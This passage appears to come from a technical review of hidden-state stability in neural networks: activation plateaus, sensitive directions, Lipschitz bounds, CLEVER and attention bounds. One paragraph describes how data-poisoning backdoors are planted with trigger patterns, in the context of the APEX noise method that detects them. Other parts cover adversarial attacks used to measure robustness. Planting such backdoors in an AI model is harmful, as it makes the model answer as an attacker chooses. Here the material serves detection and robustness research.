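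These regions are much larger than the polytopes studied in earlier research. A polytope is a piece of the space on which a network with simple on/off units is exactly linear. A path between two dissimilar prompts typically crossed one region border, while hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer switched sign along it.

### A fairer baseline for sensitive directions

The claim about sensitive directions is weaker than it first appeared. A step from a state $x$ towards another state $x'$ follows the direction $x' - x$, so it removes part of the original state while adding part of the new one. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) pointed out that it is unfair to compare this direction with ones that don't subtract the original state, such as SAE features. They proposed using the difference between two unrelated states, $x_1 - x_2$, as the baseline.

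They tested this at layer 6 of the smallest GPT-2 on about two million tokens. Directions that subtracted the original state changed the output more than those that didn't. With the new baseline, it made little difference whether $x_1$ and $x_2$ were real states or random ones with a realistic covariance. So most of the apparent advantage of real directions probably came from subtracting the original state. Heimersheim later added a note to the 2024 post saying he was less confident in that result. The same doubt applies to the gap between 20.6 and 26.2 that Giglemiani and colleagues measured, because their directions also subtract the original state. It affects the plateau result less, because that result compares starting points rather than directions.

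Every set of SAE feature directions affected the output more than noise with no preferred direction, but only some affected it more than the new baseline did. SAEs that used fewer features per state had more influential directions. Earlier work had found that replacing a state with its SAE reconstruction did far more damage than a random step of the same length, which seemed pathological. At layer 6, reconstruction did about as much damage as the new baseline, but this comparison varied between layers.

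### How layers build a plateau

Shinkle and Heimersheim traced plateaus through GPT-2 Large in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* (2025). Each layer made the flat parts a little flatter and the border sharper. They then froze one kind of component at a time by fixing its output at its average over the whole path. Freezing the attention layers made little difference, but freezing the feed-forward networks removed the plateaus completely. The plateaus survived in a version of the model without layer normalisation.

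A simple function shows how many mild layers can produce a sharp border. Let

$$g(x) = 3x^2 - 2x^3.$$

This function leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 where they are and moves every number in between away from 0.5. Applying it once moves 0.4 only to 0.352, but applying it five times moves 0.4 to 0.028 and 0.6 to 0.972, so the gap between them grows from 0.2 to 0.94. The same five applications shrink the gap between 0.2 and 0.3 from 0.1 to less than 0.0001.

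Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found plateaus in six more recent models, including Gemma-2-9B. Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception to their results. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also retested the theory's second prediction, this time by comparing perturbations along two directions with perturbations along mixtures of the two.

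They rotated a state towards each direction and recorded the angle at which the displacement near the end of the network crossed a threshold. To describe the mixtures, let $u$ and $v$ be the amounts of each direction in a perturbation that just reaches the threshold, as fractions of the amount needed when that direction is used alone. They fitted the curve

$$u^p + v^p = 1.$$

If only the overall size of the perturbation matters, $p$ is 2. If each of the two directions has an independent threshold, $p$ is much larger, because splitting a perturbation between them keeps it below both thresholds.

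In Gemma-2-9B, the median $p$ was 2.30 for directions that represent a concept, such as the average difference between prompts like "He ran home" and "She ran home". It was 2.19 for SAE features and about 2.0 for random directions. Differences between randomly paired real states also gave about 2.0, so the higher value for concept directions is less likely to come merely from how real states are distributed. The value for concept directions was above 2 in all six models.

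The effect is consistent but small. With $p$ = 2.3 and two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture has to be only about 5% larger than a perturbation along one of them. Error correction would explain this, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also consider other explanations. For instance, the layers might move any slightly displaced state back towards the surface on which real states lie, without treating features separately.

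### APEX

Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, perturb every layer at once, mostly in image classifiers. After each layer's nonlinear function $\phi$, they add independent Gaussian noise to every number:

$$\tilde a_l = \phi(z_l) + \sigma\,\xi_l,$$

where $z_l$ is the layer's value before the nonlinear function, $\xi_l$ is a fresh random vector and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. The picture and the weights stay the same. They run each picture 1,000 times, or 100 times for the large ImageNet dataset, and count how often each class wins.

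When the noise is small, the result depends mainly on the picture. A typical photograph of a horse remained "horse" in most runs at $\sigma$ = 0.2, while an unusual one soon drifted to "bird" or "airplane". Ren and colleagues define a picture's escape noise as the smallest $\sigma$ at which it keeps its original class in at most half of the runs.

With very large noise, the picture stops mattering. Their proof uses ReLU, a nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Scaling the input of ReLU by $\sigma$ scales its output by $\sigma$, and ReLU never moves two vectors further apart. It follows that

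$$\|\mathrm{ReLU}(\sigma a + b) - \sigma\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a)\| \le \|b\|.$$

Applying this layer by layer splits the final class scores into $\sigma$ times a vector that depends only on the weights and the noise, plus a remainder that contains everything that depends on the picture. However large $\sigma$ becomes, no entry of the remainder exceeds some bound $C$ in absolute value. If the leading class in the noise vector is ahead by $\delta$, every picture gets the same winning class once $\sigma$ exceeds $2C/\delta$. For example, if $C$ is 10 and $\delta$ is 0.5, the threshold is $\sigma$ = 40. The winner still varies from run to run because the noise does, but how often each class wins depends only on the network.

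Several experiments tested the small-noise case. In one, Ren and colleagues removed all the pictures of one class from the CIFAR-10 dataset and gave its label to half the pictures of another class, so nothing in the pictures distinguished the two labels. As the noise in the hidden layers increased, predictions shifted steadily from one label to the other. Noise in the pictures or the weights did not cause a steady shift.

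In another experiment, they trained networks with increasing shares of random labels, and the average escape noise fell as that share rose. On both ImageNet and CIFAR-100, escape noise also correlated strongly with existing measures of how typical a picture is. Escape noise stayed roughly constant during training while average softmax confidence rose, so it isn't just another measure of confidence.

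The comparison between networks has a weakness because $\sigma$ is an absolute size. Multiplying one ReLU layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, but noise added between those two layers then has a tenth of its former effect. Part of the difference between networks trained on clean and random labels could therefore come from the scale of their hidden states. This problem doesn't affect comparisons between pictures within one network.

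Ren and colleagues studied how large noise affects backdoored networks. An attacker creates a backdoor by adding poisoned examples to the training data, so that the network outputs a chosen class whenever a trigger pattern appears in a picture. Across five kinds of attack and three combinations of network and dataset, large noise made the backdoored networks choose the attacker's class almost every time, even though the pictures contained no trigger, whereas clean networks spread their predictions over many classes. The effect was weaker in DeiT, an image transformer, where predictions first gathered on the attacker's class and then partly spread out again as the noise increased.

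### Slope and distance to a border

*Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks* (Nonaka, 2026), a student thesis proposal, gives an exact definition of a plateau. For a hidden state $h$ and a chosen radius $r$, it starts with the set of all states whose output is within $r$ of the output for $h$. The plateau of $h$ is the connected part of that set that contains $h$. Increasing $r$ never shrinks the plateau, and every continuous network has plateaus by this definition, even before training.

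Training adds the sharp border, which makes the choice of $r$ matter less. With the function $g$ applied five times and a starting point of 0, raising $r$ from 0.03 to 0.5 moves the plateau's edge only from about 0.40 to 0.50. On a straight line with a slope of 1, the edge would move from 0.03 to 0.50.

As with the earlier tanh curve, a state can have a very small slope and still be close to the border.

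| Starting point | Output after five steps | Slope | Distance to the border at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.000000001 | 0.0000002 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.00006 | 0.005 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.028 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.6 | 0 |

Between 0.3 and 0.2, the distance to the border grows by half, while the slope falls by a factor of about 26,000.

Slope correctly ranks the points on this one curve by their distance from the border, but it can misrank points when regions differ in width. Compressing the curve to a tenth of its width moves the border to 0.05. A state at 0 on the compressed curve then has a slope of zero and is 0.05 from the border. The state at 0.4 on the original curve has a slope of 1.2, yet it is 0.1 from its own border, twice as far.

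Measurements in language models show a similar pattern. Shinkle and Heimersheim computed the size of the feed-forward networks' Jacobians along a path between two prompts. It was low on the plateaus and rose to a sharp peak at the border, so a Jacobian taken well inside a plateau would give little warning of the change ahead. (Rounding can also produce flat stretches, at much smaller step sizes.)

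Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, moved a state around a circle and measured how fast the state a few layers later moved in response. The speed at the starting state, which measures local slope, did not distinguish real states from artificial ones with a similar distribution. But on a circle through two real states, the speed rose to a peak, or barrier, between them, while pairs of artificial states generally had no barrier. Barrier height separated real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC between 0.938 and 0.996 in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

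They also tested whether these low-speed areas affect the output by pushing states from English text towards Chinese in Llama 3.1 8B. With the best fixed step, 8.2% of next tokens on a general web dataset were still in a script other than Chinese. Choosing each step so that the state landed at the low point of the neighbouring area reduced this to 6.6%.

Finding the border of a stable region requires perturbing the hidden state in more than one direction, with steps large enough to reach the border. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that sensitivity, measured by KL divergence, differed by a factor of up to about 70 between directions. Scanning a few directions gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest border, because a border may be closer in an untested direction.

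## Lipschitz constants and the worst-case direction

Ruling out a worse direction requires the Lipschitz constant or an upper bound on it, because the gain can't exceed that number in any direction. For example, if a state has a margin of 1 and the margin can change by at most 2 per unit of movement, the answer can't flip within a distance of 0.5.

The accuracy of the safe distance depends on the estimate of the Lipschitz constant. Suppose the true constant is 2, which gives a safe distance of 0.5. If a method estimates the constant as 20, the distance comes out as 0.05, which is still safe but ten times smaller than it needs to be. If it estimates the constant as 0.2, the distance comes out as 5, even though a change of size 0.6 might flip the answer.

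### Multiplying the norms of the layers

For a single weight matrix $W$, the largest gain is its spectral norm $\|W\|$, which equals its largest singular value. When one function feeds into another, the largest gain of the pair can't exceed the product of their largest gains. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, state the resulting bound for a simple layered network:

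$$\mathrm{Lip}[f] \le \prod_{l} \|W_l\|.$$

This holds if the nonlinear functions between the matrices have Lipschitz constants of at most 1, as ReLU and tanh do. GELU, which many transformers use, has a constant of about 1.13, according to Luo and colleagues, so each GELU layer multiplies the product by about 1.13.

The bound takes little computation because it needs only the weights, but it assumes that each layer's most amplified direction feeds into the next layer's most amplified direction. For example, the matrix diag(3, 1/3) triples one coordinate and divides the other by three, and diag(1/3, 3) undoes this, so their product is the identity, with norm 1. But each matrix has norm 3, so the bound is 9. With ten such pairs in a row, the bound is about 3.5 billion, even though the network returns its input unchanged.

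Farid's six-layer language model had a milder version of this problem. SeqLip, a 2018 method that Luo and colleagues describe, tightens the bound by measuring how well the main directions of neighbouring layers line up. In a wide ReLU network whose main directions were random and independent, each join between layers would lower the bound by a factor of about π. Ten layers have nine joins, so the bound would fall by a factor of roughly 30,000. The directions in trained layers aren't independent, so we can't assume the same reduction without measuring their alignment.

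Residual connections loosen the bound further. If a layer adds $\phi(x)$ to $x$, the bound for the sum is $1 + \mathrm{Lip}[\phi]$, the worst case, in which the change in $\phi(x)$ reinforces the change in $x$. With $\phi(x) = -x/2$ the bound is 1.5, but the layer halves every change. A transformer with 24 blocks performs 48 of these additions. If every added function had a Lipschitz constant of 1, the bound for the whole stack would be 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion.

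### The largest singular value of the Jacobian

The obvious fix is to multiply the layers together before taking the norm. For tiny changes around one hidden state, the Jacobian $J$ between two layers gives this product, including all the cancellation between layers. Its largest singular value is the largest gain for any tiny change to that state.

For two hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, $J$ has nearly 17 million entries. Power iteration finds the largest singular value of $J$ without computing the full matrix, using two operations that standard machine learning software provides. A Jacobian-vector product, $Jv$, takes a small change $v$ at the earlier layer and gives the resulting change at the later one. A vector-Jacobian product, which is ordinary backpropagation, multiplies a vector at the later layer by $J^\top$.

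1. Run the network on the input, and keep the hidden state at the earlier layer.
2. Draw a random vector $v$ and scale it to length 1.
3. Compute $u = Jv$. The length of $u$ is the current estimate.
4. Compute $w = J^\top u$.
5. Set $v = w/\|w\|$ and go back to step 3, until the estimate stops changing.

Each round multiplies the component of $v$ along each singular direction by the square of that direction's gain, so the component with the largest gain gradually dominates. If the two largest gains are 10 and 5, the ratio of the second component to the first falls below 1% of its starting value in four rounds. If they are 10 and 9, this takes 22 rounds. The estimate never exceeds the true value, so stopping early makes the network look more stable than it is.

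It's important to alternate the two products, because repeatedly multiplying by $J$ alone finds an eigenvalue, which can be very different from the norm. Let $J$ have rows (0, 10) and (0, 0), and start from $v$ = (0.6, 0.8). The first multiplication gives (8, 0) and the second gives (0, 0), because both eigenvalues are zero. The alternating method also gets a gain of 8 in its first round, but it then multiplies (8, 0) by $J^\top$ to get (0, 80), which scales to (0, 1), and the second round finds the correct gain of 10. It is easy to leave out $J^\top$ by mistake with transformers, because the hidden states at both layers have the same length and $J$ can be applied repeatedly.

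The researcher also has to decide which tokens' states $v$ may change. If $v$ covers only the last token's state, the norm leaves out the effects of changes to earlier states, which reach the last token through attention. Including more positions can raise the norm but never lower it.

The largest singular value describes a single state, while the local Lipschitz constant is the largest value it takes anywhere in a neighbourhood, which can be far higher. On the earlier curve tanh(50$x$), for example, the slope is tiny at $x$ = 0.1 but reaches 50 at zero. The value at one state is therefore a lower bound on the local constant, and a safe distance calculated from it may be far too large.

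### Most and least sensitive directions

Power iteration also produces the direction in which the largest gain occurs. The singular value decomposition of $J$ gives a set of perpendicular input directions $v_i$, matching output directions $u_i$ and gains $\sigma_i$, such that

$$Jv_i = \sigma_i u_i.$$

A tiny step along $v_1$ grows by the largest factor, $\sigma_1$, and comes out along $u_1$. In the example matrix with rows (0, 10) and (0, 0), a step along (0, 1) grows tenfold, while a step along (1, 0), the least sensitive direction, shrinks to zero.

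A random direction spreads its length over all of these. In $n$ dimensions, its root-mean-square gain is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sigma_i^2}.$$

Suppose a state has 1,000 dimensions, with a gain of 10 in one direction and 0.5 in all the others. A typical random perturbation then has a gain of 0.59, so it shrinks. Trying more random perturbations hardly helps to find the gain of 10, since the largest gain among a million of them would be only about 1.6.

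Lipshutz, Feather and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiating image representations in terms of their local geometry*, used sensitive directions to compare image networks. They measured sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix, which describes how much a small change to an image alters a noisy response. If every output has independent noise of the same size, this matrix is $J^\top J$ up to a constant, and its eigenvectors are the singular vectors above. They then searched for the pair of distortions for which the networks' relative sensitivity differed most. These distortions separated four models of the early visual system far more than random distortions did.

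They repeated the search on 26 layers from versions of AlexNet and ResNet50, two image classifiers. Among versions trained on ordinary or stylised pictures, the distortions separated the networks by architecture, with AlexNet more sensitive in the uneven parts of a picture and ResNet50 in the smooth parts. When the comparison instead included some versions with adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples as training data, the distortions separated the networks by training method. A sensitive direction found in one network may therefore be a poor test of another, even if they share an architecture.

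### CLEVER and Goodfellow's staircase

Power iteration looks at one point. In 2018, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried to estimate the largest gain over a whole neighbourhood, in networks big enough for the ImageNet dataset. Their score, CLEVER, starts from a theorem. If $f_c$ is the score of the predicted class and $L_j$ is the Lipschitz constant of the difference $f_c - f_j$, the answer stays the same for every change $\delta$ with

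$$\|\delta\| \le \min_{j \ne c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_j(x)}{L_j}.$$

For the first toy model, this gives 1/√2, or about 0.71, which matches the exact distance to the tie found earlier. When $L_j$ holds only within a radius $R$, the result is also capped at $R$.

CLEVER replaces $L_j$ with an estimate, so the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. For each picture and rival class, Weng and colleagues drew 1,024 random points from a ball around the picture, computed the length of the gradient of $f_c - f_j$ at each, and kept the largest value. They did this 500 times. The true maximum is probably higher than any sampled value, so they fitted a curve to the 500 batch maxima and extrapolated to estimate it.

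The curve comes from extreme value theory. If the maximum of many independent draws settles into a stable distribution after suitable rescaling, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end:

$$P(\text{maximum} \le y) = \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{a-y}{b}\right)^{c}\right) \quad \text{for } y < a.$$

The fitted endpoint $a$ is the estimate of $L_j$. A statistical test found the curve consistent with the batch maxima for nearly all pictures. This supports the curve's shape for the sampled values, but the test can't detect a steep spot that the samples missed.

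Attacks offer a more direct check, because an attack that flips the answer at some distance proves that the safe distance is shorter. For ResNet-50, with the second most likely class as the target, the attack needed an average Euclidean change of 0.212. The average CLEVER score was 0.134, which is smaller, as a lower bound should be. But on Inception-v3, the score exceeded the attack's change for up to 25% of pictures, depending on the target class. On ResNet-50 and MobileNet, the share was at most 4%. Weng and colleagues point out that the excess was fairly small, but the score was not a lower bound for those pictures.

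Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that the error has no limit. Take an ordinary, fragile classifier and round its input first, using

$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil cx \rceil}{c}.$$

With $c$ = 255, this rounds each pixel to 8 bits and barely affects the classifier's behaviour. But $h$ is flat everywhere except at its jumps, so the gradient is zero at essentially every random point. CLEVER therefore gives the network the highest possible score, $R$, as if its output were constant.

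The theorem requires Lipschitz continuity, which a staircase with jumps lacks, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with steep ramps. If the input is a single number and the ramps take up one ten-millionth of each step, the slope on a ramp is ten million, but all 512,000 of CLEVER's samples would miss the ramps about 95% of the time. Goodfellow added that computer rounding can create the same problem by accident, for instance when a unit saturates and its gradient rounds to zero, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens. He argued that CLEVER's estimate of a bound should not be treated as a bound.

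Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who designed CLEVER, replied later that year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They argued that the score is for people who know how their network processes its input and can therefore work around the steps that rounding creates. Their method runs the rounded input through the network as usual, but computes the gradient as if rounding had left the input unchanged. When they tested this on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier, rounding no longer made the network look more robust. With the runner-up class as the target, the average score was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 after rounding colours to 3 bits and 0.115 after JPEG compression.

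This is a good answer for a rounding step that someone has deliberately put in front of a network, but it doesn't help with steep places that nobody knows about. The stable regions of trained transformers are also flat with steep borders, but they come from the combined effect of many layers, so there is no separate step to bypass. The same paper introduced a second version of CLEVER that accounts for curvature, but this version estimates the largest curvature by sampling, so it can miss a steep border in the same way.

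### Why attention has no global constant

In a transformer, even the product of norms does not bound the gain, because attention multiplies hidden states by each other. An attention head gives each token a weighted average of vectors from all the tokens. The weights are a softmax of dot products between the tokens' states. Kim and colleagues proved that the gain of this operation has no upper limit if the inputs can be any size.

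Their argument is easiest to follow with one number per token. The output for token $i$ is

$$f_i = \sum_j P_{ij}x_j, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{e^{a x_i x_j}}{\sum_k e^{a x_i x_k}},$$

where $a$ comes from the learned weights. If $x_i$ = 0, every product is zero, all tokens get equal weight, and the output is their mean. The derivative at that point is

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i} = a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1, \dots, x_N) + \frac{1}{N}.$$

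When $a = 1$ and the three tokens are $x_i = 0$, 10 and −10, the derivative is 67. Moving $x_i$ from 0 to 0.1 moves the output from 0 to about 5.8, because a slight move away from zero shifts the weight towards one of the distant tokens. If the tokens are 0, 100 and −100, the derivative is 6,667, and it grows without bound as the other two tokens move further apart.

Limiting the size of the inputs makes the Lipschitz constant finite again. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that this is a minor restriction in practice, because the set of possible inputs is finite and therefore bounded. But the constant can still be enormous, as the three-token example shows.

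*How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) shows that, for inputs of bounded size, attention's Lipschitz constant grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of tokens. For reasonable lengths, this growth rate can't be improved. For very long sequences, the paper gives a different bound that doesn't depend on length. Experiments on the early language models GPT-2 and BERT supported the theory.

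Layer normalisation keeps attention's inputs bounded in most transformers. Before each attention layer, it subtracts the state's mean, divides by its standard deviation and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. The result has roughly the same length regardless of the original state's length.

The division in layer normalisation has no finite global Lipschitz constant either. Luo and colleagues show that the layer's Jacobian contains the factor 1 divided by the standard deviation. Ignoring the learned weights, the largest gain is 0.1 for a state with a standard deviation of 10, but 100 for one with a standard deviation of 0.01. Implementations normally add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. If that constant is 0.00001, the gain can't exceed about 316. A worst-case bound for the whole model has to include this maximum gain at every normalisation step, even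 if the gains for real states are never close to it.

### A bound that uses the attention weights

Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, get a smaller bound by looking at where a head's attention goes on a particular input. If $X$ holds the token vectors and $P$ the attention weights, then

$$\|J\| \le \|W_V\|\left(\|P\| + 2\|X\|^2\|A\|\max_i \|M(P_i)\|\right).$$

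$W_V$ is the matrix that produces the vectors to be averaged, $A$ combines the matrices behind the dot products, and $P_i$ is the row of weights for token $i$. The first term covers changes in the vectors that the head averages. The second covers changes in the weights, and it depends on the Jacobian of softmax,

$$M(p) = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top.$$

If $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the two largest weights in a row, the norm of $M(p)$ is at most

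$$p_{(1)}\left(1 - p_{(1)} + p_{(2)}\right).$$

Splitting attention evenly between two tokens gives 0.5, the highest possible value. Putting 99% of the weight on one of two tokens gives 0.02, and spreading it evenly over 100 tokens gives 0.01. Attention weights therefore respond most strongly to a small change when they are split evenly between two tokens. In ViT-L, a large image transformer, this expression was off by an average of 3.5%, while an earlier bound on the same quantity was off by 85%.

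Concentrated attention makes some quantities smaller, but it can increase $\|P\|$. If all the tokens in an image attend to the same one, $\|P\|$ rises to the square root of the number of tokens, which is 14 for the 196 tokens Yudin and colleagues used.

The three tokens 0, 10 and −10 make it possible to compare the bounds by hand, with every weight matrix equal to 1.

| Source of the bound | Value |
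|---|---|
| Specformer, an earlier method for making image transformers robust | 4,800 |
| Castin and colleagues | 625 |
| Yudin and colleagues | 134 |
| Actual largest gain | 67 |

The comparison is slightly unfair to Castin and colleagues, because their bound covers every set of three tokens of size up to 10, while the new bound applies to one input at a time. But the new bound was also tighter than the earlier ones in ViT-L, on 5,000 ImageNet pictures. Extending it to a neighbourhood of an input requires finding the largest value each term can take there.

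Yudin and colleagues turned the formula into a training penalty called JaSMin. For each head, it takes the token whose softmax bound is largest and adds the logarithm of that bound to the training loss. This pushes attention towards one token or an even spread, and away from splits between two tokens. A second version penalises the ratio between that bound and a similar one for the $k$-th largest weight, which favours an even spread over at least $k$ tokens. This version doesn't work directly with the causal masks of GPT-style language models, because the first few tokens have fewer than $k$ tokens to attend to.

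They trained ViT-B, a smaller image transformer, on the CIFAR-100 dataset and measured its accuracy on clean images and under two attacks. PGD repeatedly follows the gradient, and they let it change each pixel by up to 4/255. AutoAttack is stronger, and they limited it to 2/255.

| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.1% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| JaSMin, first version | 88.8% | 18.9% | 3.6% |
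| JaSMin, second version with $k$ = 10 | 91.1% | 15.5% | 2.5% |

Power iteration on the whole network except the first step, which turns the picture into tokens, showed that the penalty considerably reduced the largest gain at the test pictures. So controlling the attention weights makes the network less sensitive overall. The practical benefit is small, since AutoAttack still defeats the network on more than 96% of pictures. The penalty may also weaken the gradients that the attacks follow, in which case part of the improvement would come from the same masking that misled CLEVER.

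### How far current bounds reach

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently for every network. Researchers have to choose between guaranteed bounds, tight estimates and methods that scale to large networks. The table sorts the main methods using the 2026 review by Luo and colleagues, with power iteration on the Jacobian added.

| Method | What it gives | Guarantee? | Where it works |
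|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | Upper bound for all inputs | Yes | Large layered networks, but very loose |
| LipSDP | Tighter upper bound for all inputs | Yes | Layered networks, at high cost |
| Fast-Lip | Upper bound near one input | Yes | ReLU networks |
| LipMIP | Exact constant within a region | Yes | Small ReLU networks |
| CLEVER | Estimate near one input | No | ImageNet classifiers |
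| Power iteration on the Jacobian | Largest gain at one state, approached from below | No | Transformers such as ViT-B |

LipSDP replaces each nonlinear function with limits on its slope, which for ReLU are 0 and 1, and computes the smallest upper bound on the Lipschitz constant that it can prove from those limits. Fast-Lip identifies which ReLU units are certain to stay on or off near an input, and allows for either state in the rest. LipMIP represents the states of those undecided units as integer variables and searches through the combinations, so the computation it needs grows quickly with the size of the network.

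None of these gives a tight guarantee for a whole large language model, and Luo and colleagues still list scaling certificates to large transformers as an open challenge. Bounds for single attention layers scale further, as the tests on ViT-L and GPT-2 show, but combining them across a model reintroduces the product of norms and the extra factor for each residual connection.

Text also needs its own measure of distance. LipsLev, another method in the review, counts the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. It trains classifiers in which one edit can change the difference between two class scores by at most 1, so if the top class leads by 3.5, no three edits can change the prediction. So far the method covers convolutional text classifiers, which are much simpler than transformers.

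The alternative is to build the limit into the architecture. Kim and colleagues replaced the dot products in attention with squared distances and required two weight matrices to be equal, which gives a finite Lipschitz constant for inputs of any size. LipsFormer also changes the normalisation so that it no longer divides by the standard deviation.

Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, go further, with a transformer whose gain for the token it is processing can't exceed 1 in any context. They design each layer as a gradient descent step on a convex function, and limit the step size so that the step can't move two points further apart. In one dimension, this holds if the function's slope never falls as $x$ increases and never rises by more than 1 per unit of $x$, and the step size is at most 2. They also prove that such networks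 can approximate any function within the same limits. The theorem doesn't show that training would find a good approximation, and it can't be used to certify an existing language model. The limit of 1 also applies only while the other tokens stay fixed. The Lipschitz constant for changes to the context is finite too, but it depends on the depth of the network and the range of the inputs, and can be larger than 1.

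## The distance from a hidden state to a changed output

The last step of a language model is much simpler than the layers before it. Each logit is a dot product with the final hidden state, so the distance from that state to a changed answer has an exact formula, and there is no need to estimate a Lipschitz constant.

### The exact distance at the final hidden state

Let $a$ be the model's answer and $j$ a rival. Adding a vector $\delta$ to the final state $h$ changes the gap between their logits by $(w_a - w_j)\cdot\delta$. A step of length $r$ closes the gap fastest when it points directly against $w_a - w_j$, and it then closes the gap by $r\|w_a - w_j\|$. The two answers therefore tie at a distance of $(z_a - z_j)/\|w_a - w_j\|$. Since any rival can take over, the stability radius is the smallest of these distances:

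$$r(h) = \min_{j \neq a} \frac{z_a - z_j}{\|w_a - w_j\|}.$$

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the states that give answer $a$ as a region with flat faces, one for each competing answer that borders it. The radius is the distance from the hidden state to the nearest face.

The nearest face can belong to an answer other than the runner-up. In the first toy model, the state (2, 1) gives A a logit of 2 and B a logit of 1, and the tie with B is 0.71 away. Suppose we add a third answer, C, with the vector (−2, 4). Its logit is 0, the lowest of the three, but its vector is 5 away from A's, so the tie with C is only 2/5 = 0.4 away, at (1.76, 1.32). Picking the rival with the smallest logit margin would select B and give a distance of 0.71 instead of 0.4.

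Still, the top token can change where the margin is small. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) ran the same texts through Qwen2.5-0.5B alone and in batches of 32, which slightly changes the numerical results. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, and at all 62 the two leading logits had been less than 0.05 apart. Even so, about 96% of positions with a gap that small kept their top token.

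The formula applies to the state after the final normalisation. In some models, this step only rescales the state and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. For these models, *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) folds the learned weights into the answer vectors and shows that the top answer depends only on the direction of the residual stream. If the model adds no constants to the logits, the same formula with the adjusted vectors also gives the exact distance in the residual stream before normalisation. But doubling the state before normalisation doubles that distance without changing any probability, so these distances are hard to compare between states of different lengths.

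### Why earlier layers allow only an approximation

At an earlier layer, the gap between two logits is a nonlinear function of the hidden state, $g_j(h)$, and the places where two answers tie form curved surfaces. The obvious substitute is to treat $g_j$ as a straight line with its current slope, which gives a distance of

$$\frac{g_j(h)}{\|\nabla g_j(h)\|}.$$

This can be wrong in either direction. On the earlier curve tanh(50$x$), it put a tie that was 0.1 away at a distance of about 110. If the slope is steep at $h$ but soon levels off, the estimate is too short instead, and there may be no tie in that direction at all. (CLEVER tries to avoid the first error by estimating the steepest slope in the whole neighbourhood.)

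DeepFool, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' method for image classifiers, repeats the straight-line approximation. It estimates the distance to a tie with each rival answer, steps to the nearest estimated tie, recomputes the slopes there and continues until the answer changes. Since the total change does flip the answer, it can't be shorter than the true distance. It may be longer, because each step only goes to the estimated tie nearest the current point. For one digit-reading network, the changes DeepFool found averaged 0.20 of the length of the image vector. The changes found by the slower search that Szegedy and colleagues had used averaged 0.25, so even a careful search can miss the minimum by a fair amount.

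*What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (Du and Ma, 2026) tested a straight-line radius on ELF, a text generator that produces hidden states for a whole passage and then converts them to tokens with a multi-layer network. Some perturbations smaller than the estimated radius still changed the token, so Du and Ma treat the estimate as a diagnostic rather than a certificate.

They also kept eight states in each passage fixed and perturbed only the states around them. Between 1.1% and 2.4% of the tokens at the fixed positions still changed, depending on the version of the model. Wherever later layers still mix information between positions, a radius for one token's state holds only if the other states stay fixed, and a better estimate for that single position would not change this.

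### The Token Constraint Bound

Liu and colleagues returned to the final state but used a different criterion. Their Token Constraint Bound (TCB) estimates how far that state can move before the vector of output probabilities $o$ changes by more than a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$.

The derivation begins with the effect of a tiny step $\Delta h$ on one token. The step raises token $i$'s logit by $w_i \cdot \Delta h$, but softmax raises its probability only if its logit rises by more than the average. The relevant average is weighted by probability:

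$$\Delta o_i \approx o_i\,(w_i - \mu)\cdot\Delta h, \qquad \mu = \sum_j o_j w_j.$$

Row $i$ of the Jacobian is therefore $o_i(w_i - \mu)$. The Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries, follows directly:

$$\|J\|_F^2 = \sum_i o_i^2\,\|w_i - \mu\|^2.$$

This norm is never smaller than the Jacobian's largest singular value, so it limits the gain of a tiny step in any direction. Dividing the tolerance by it gives the radius:

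$$\delta_{\mathrm{TCB}} = \frac{\epsilon}{\|J\|_F}.$$

A token contributes a lot to the norm if it has a high probability and its vector is far from the average. Tokens with very low probabilities contribute almost nothing, because the probability is squared.

Liu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 1 in all their experiments. With that tolerance, the first toy model (with only A and B) gives the following values.

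| Final state | Margin | Exact distance to a tie | TCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 2.5 |
| (6, 1) | 5 | 3.5 | 75 |
| (11, 1) | 10 | 7.1 | 11,000 |

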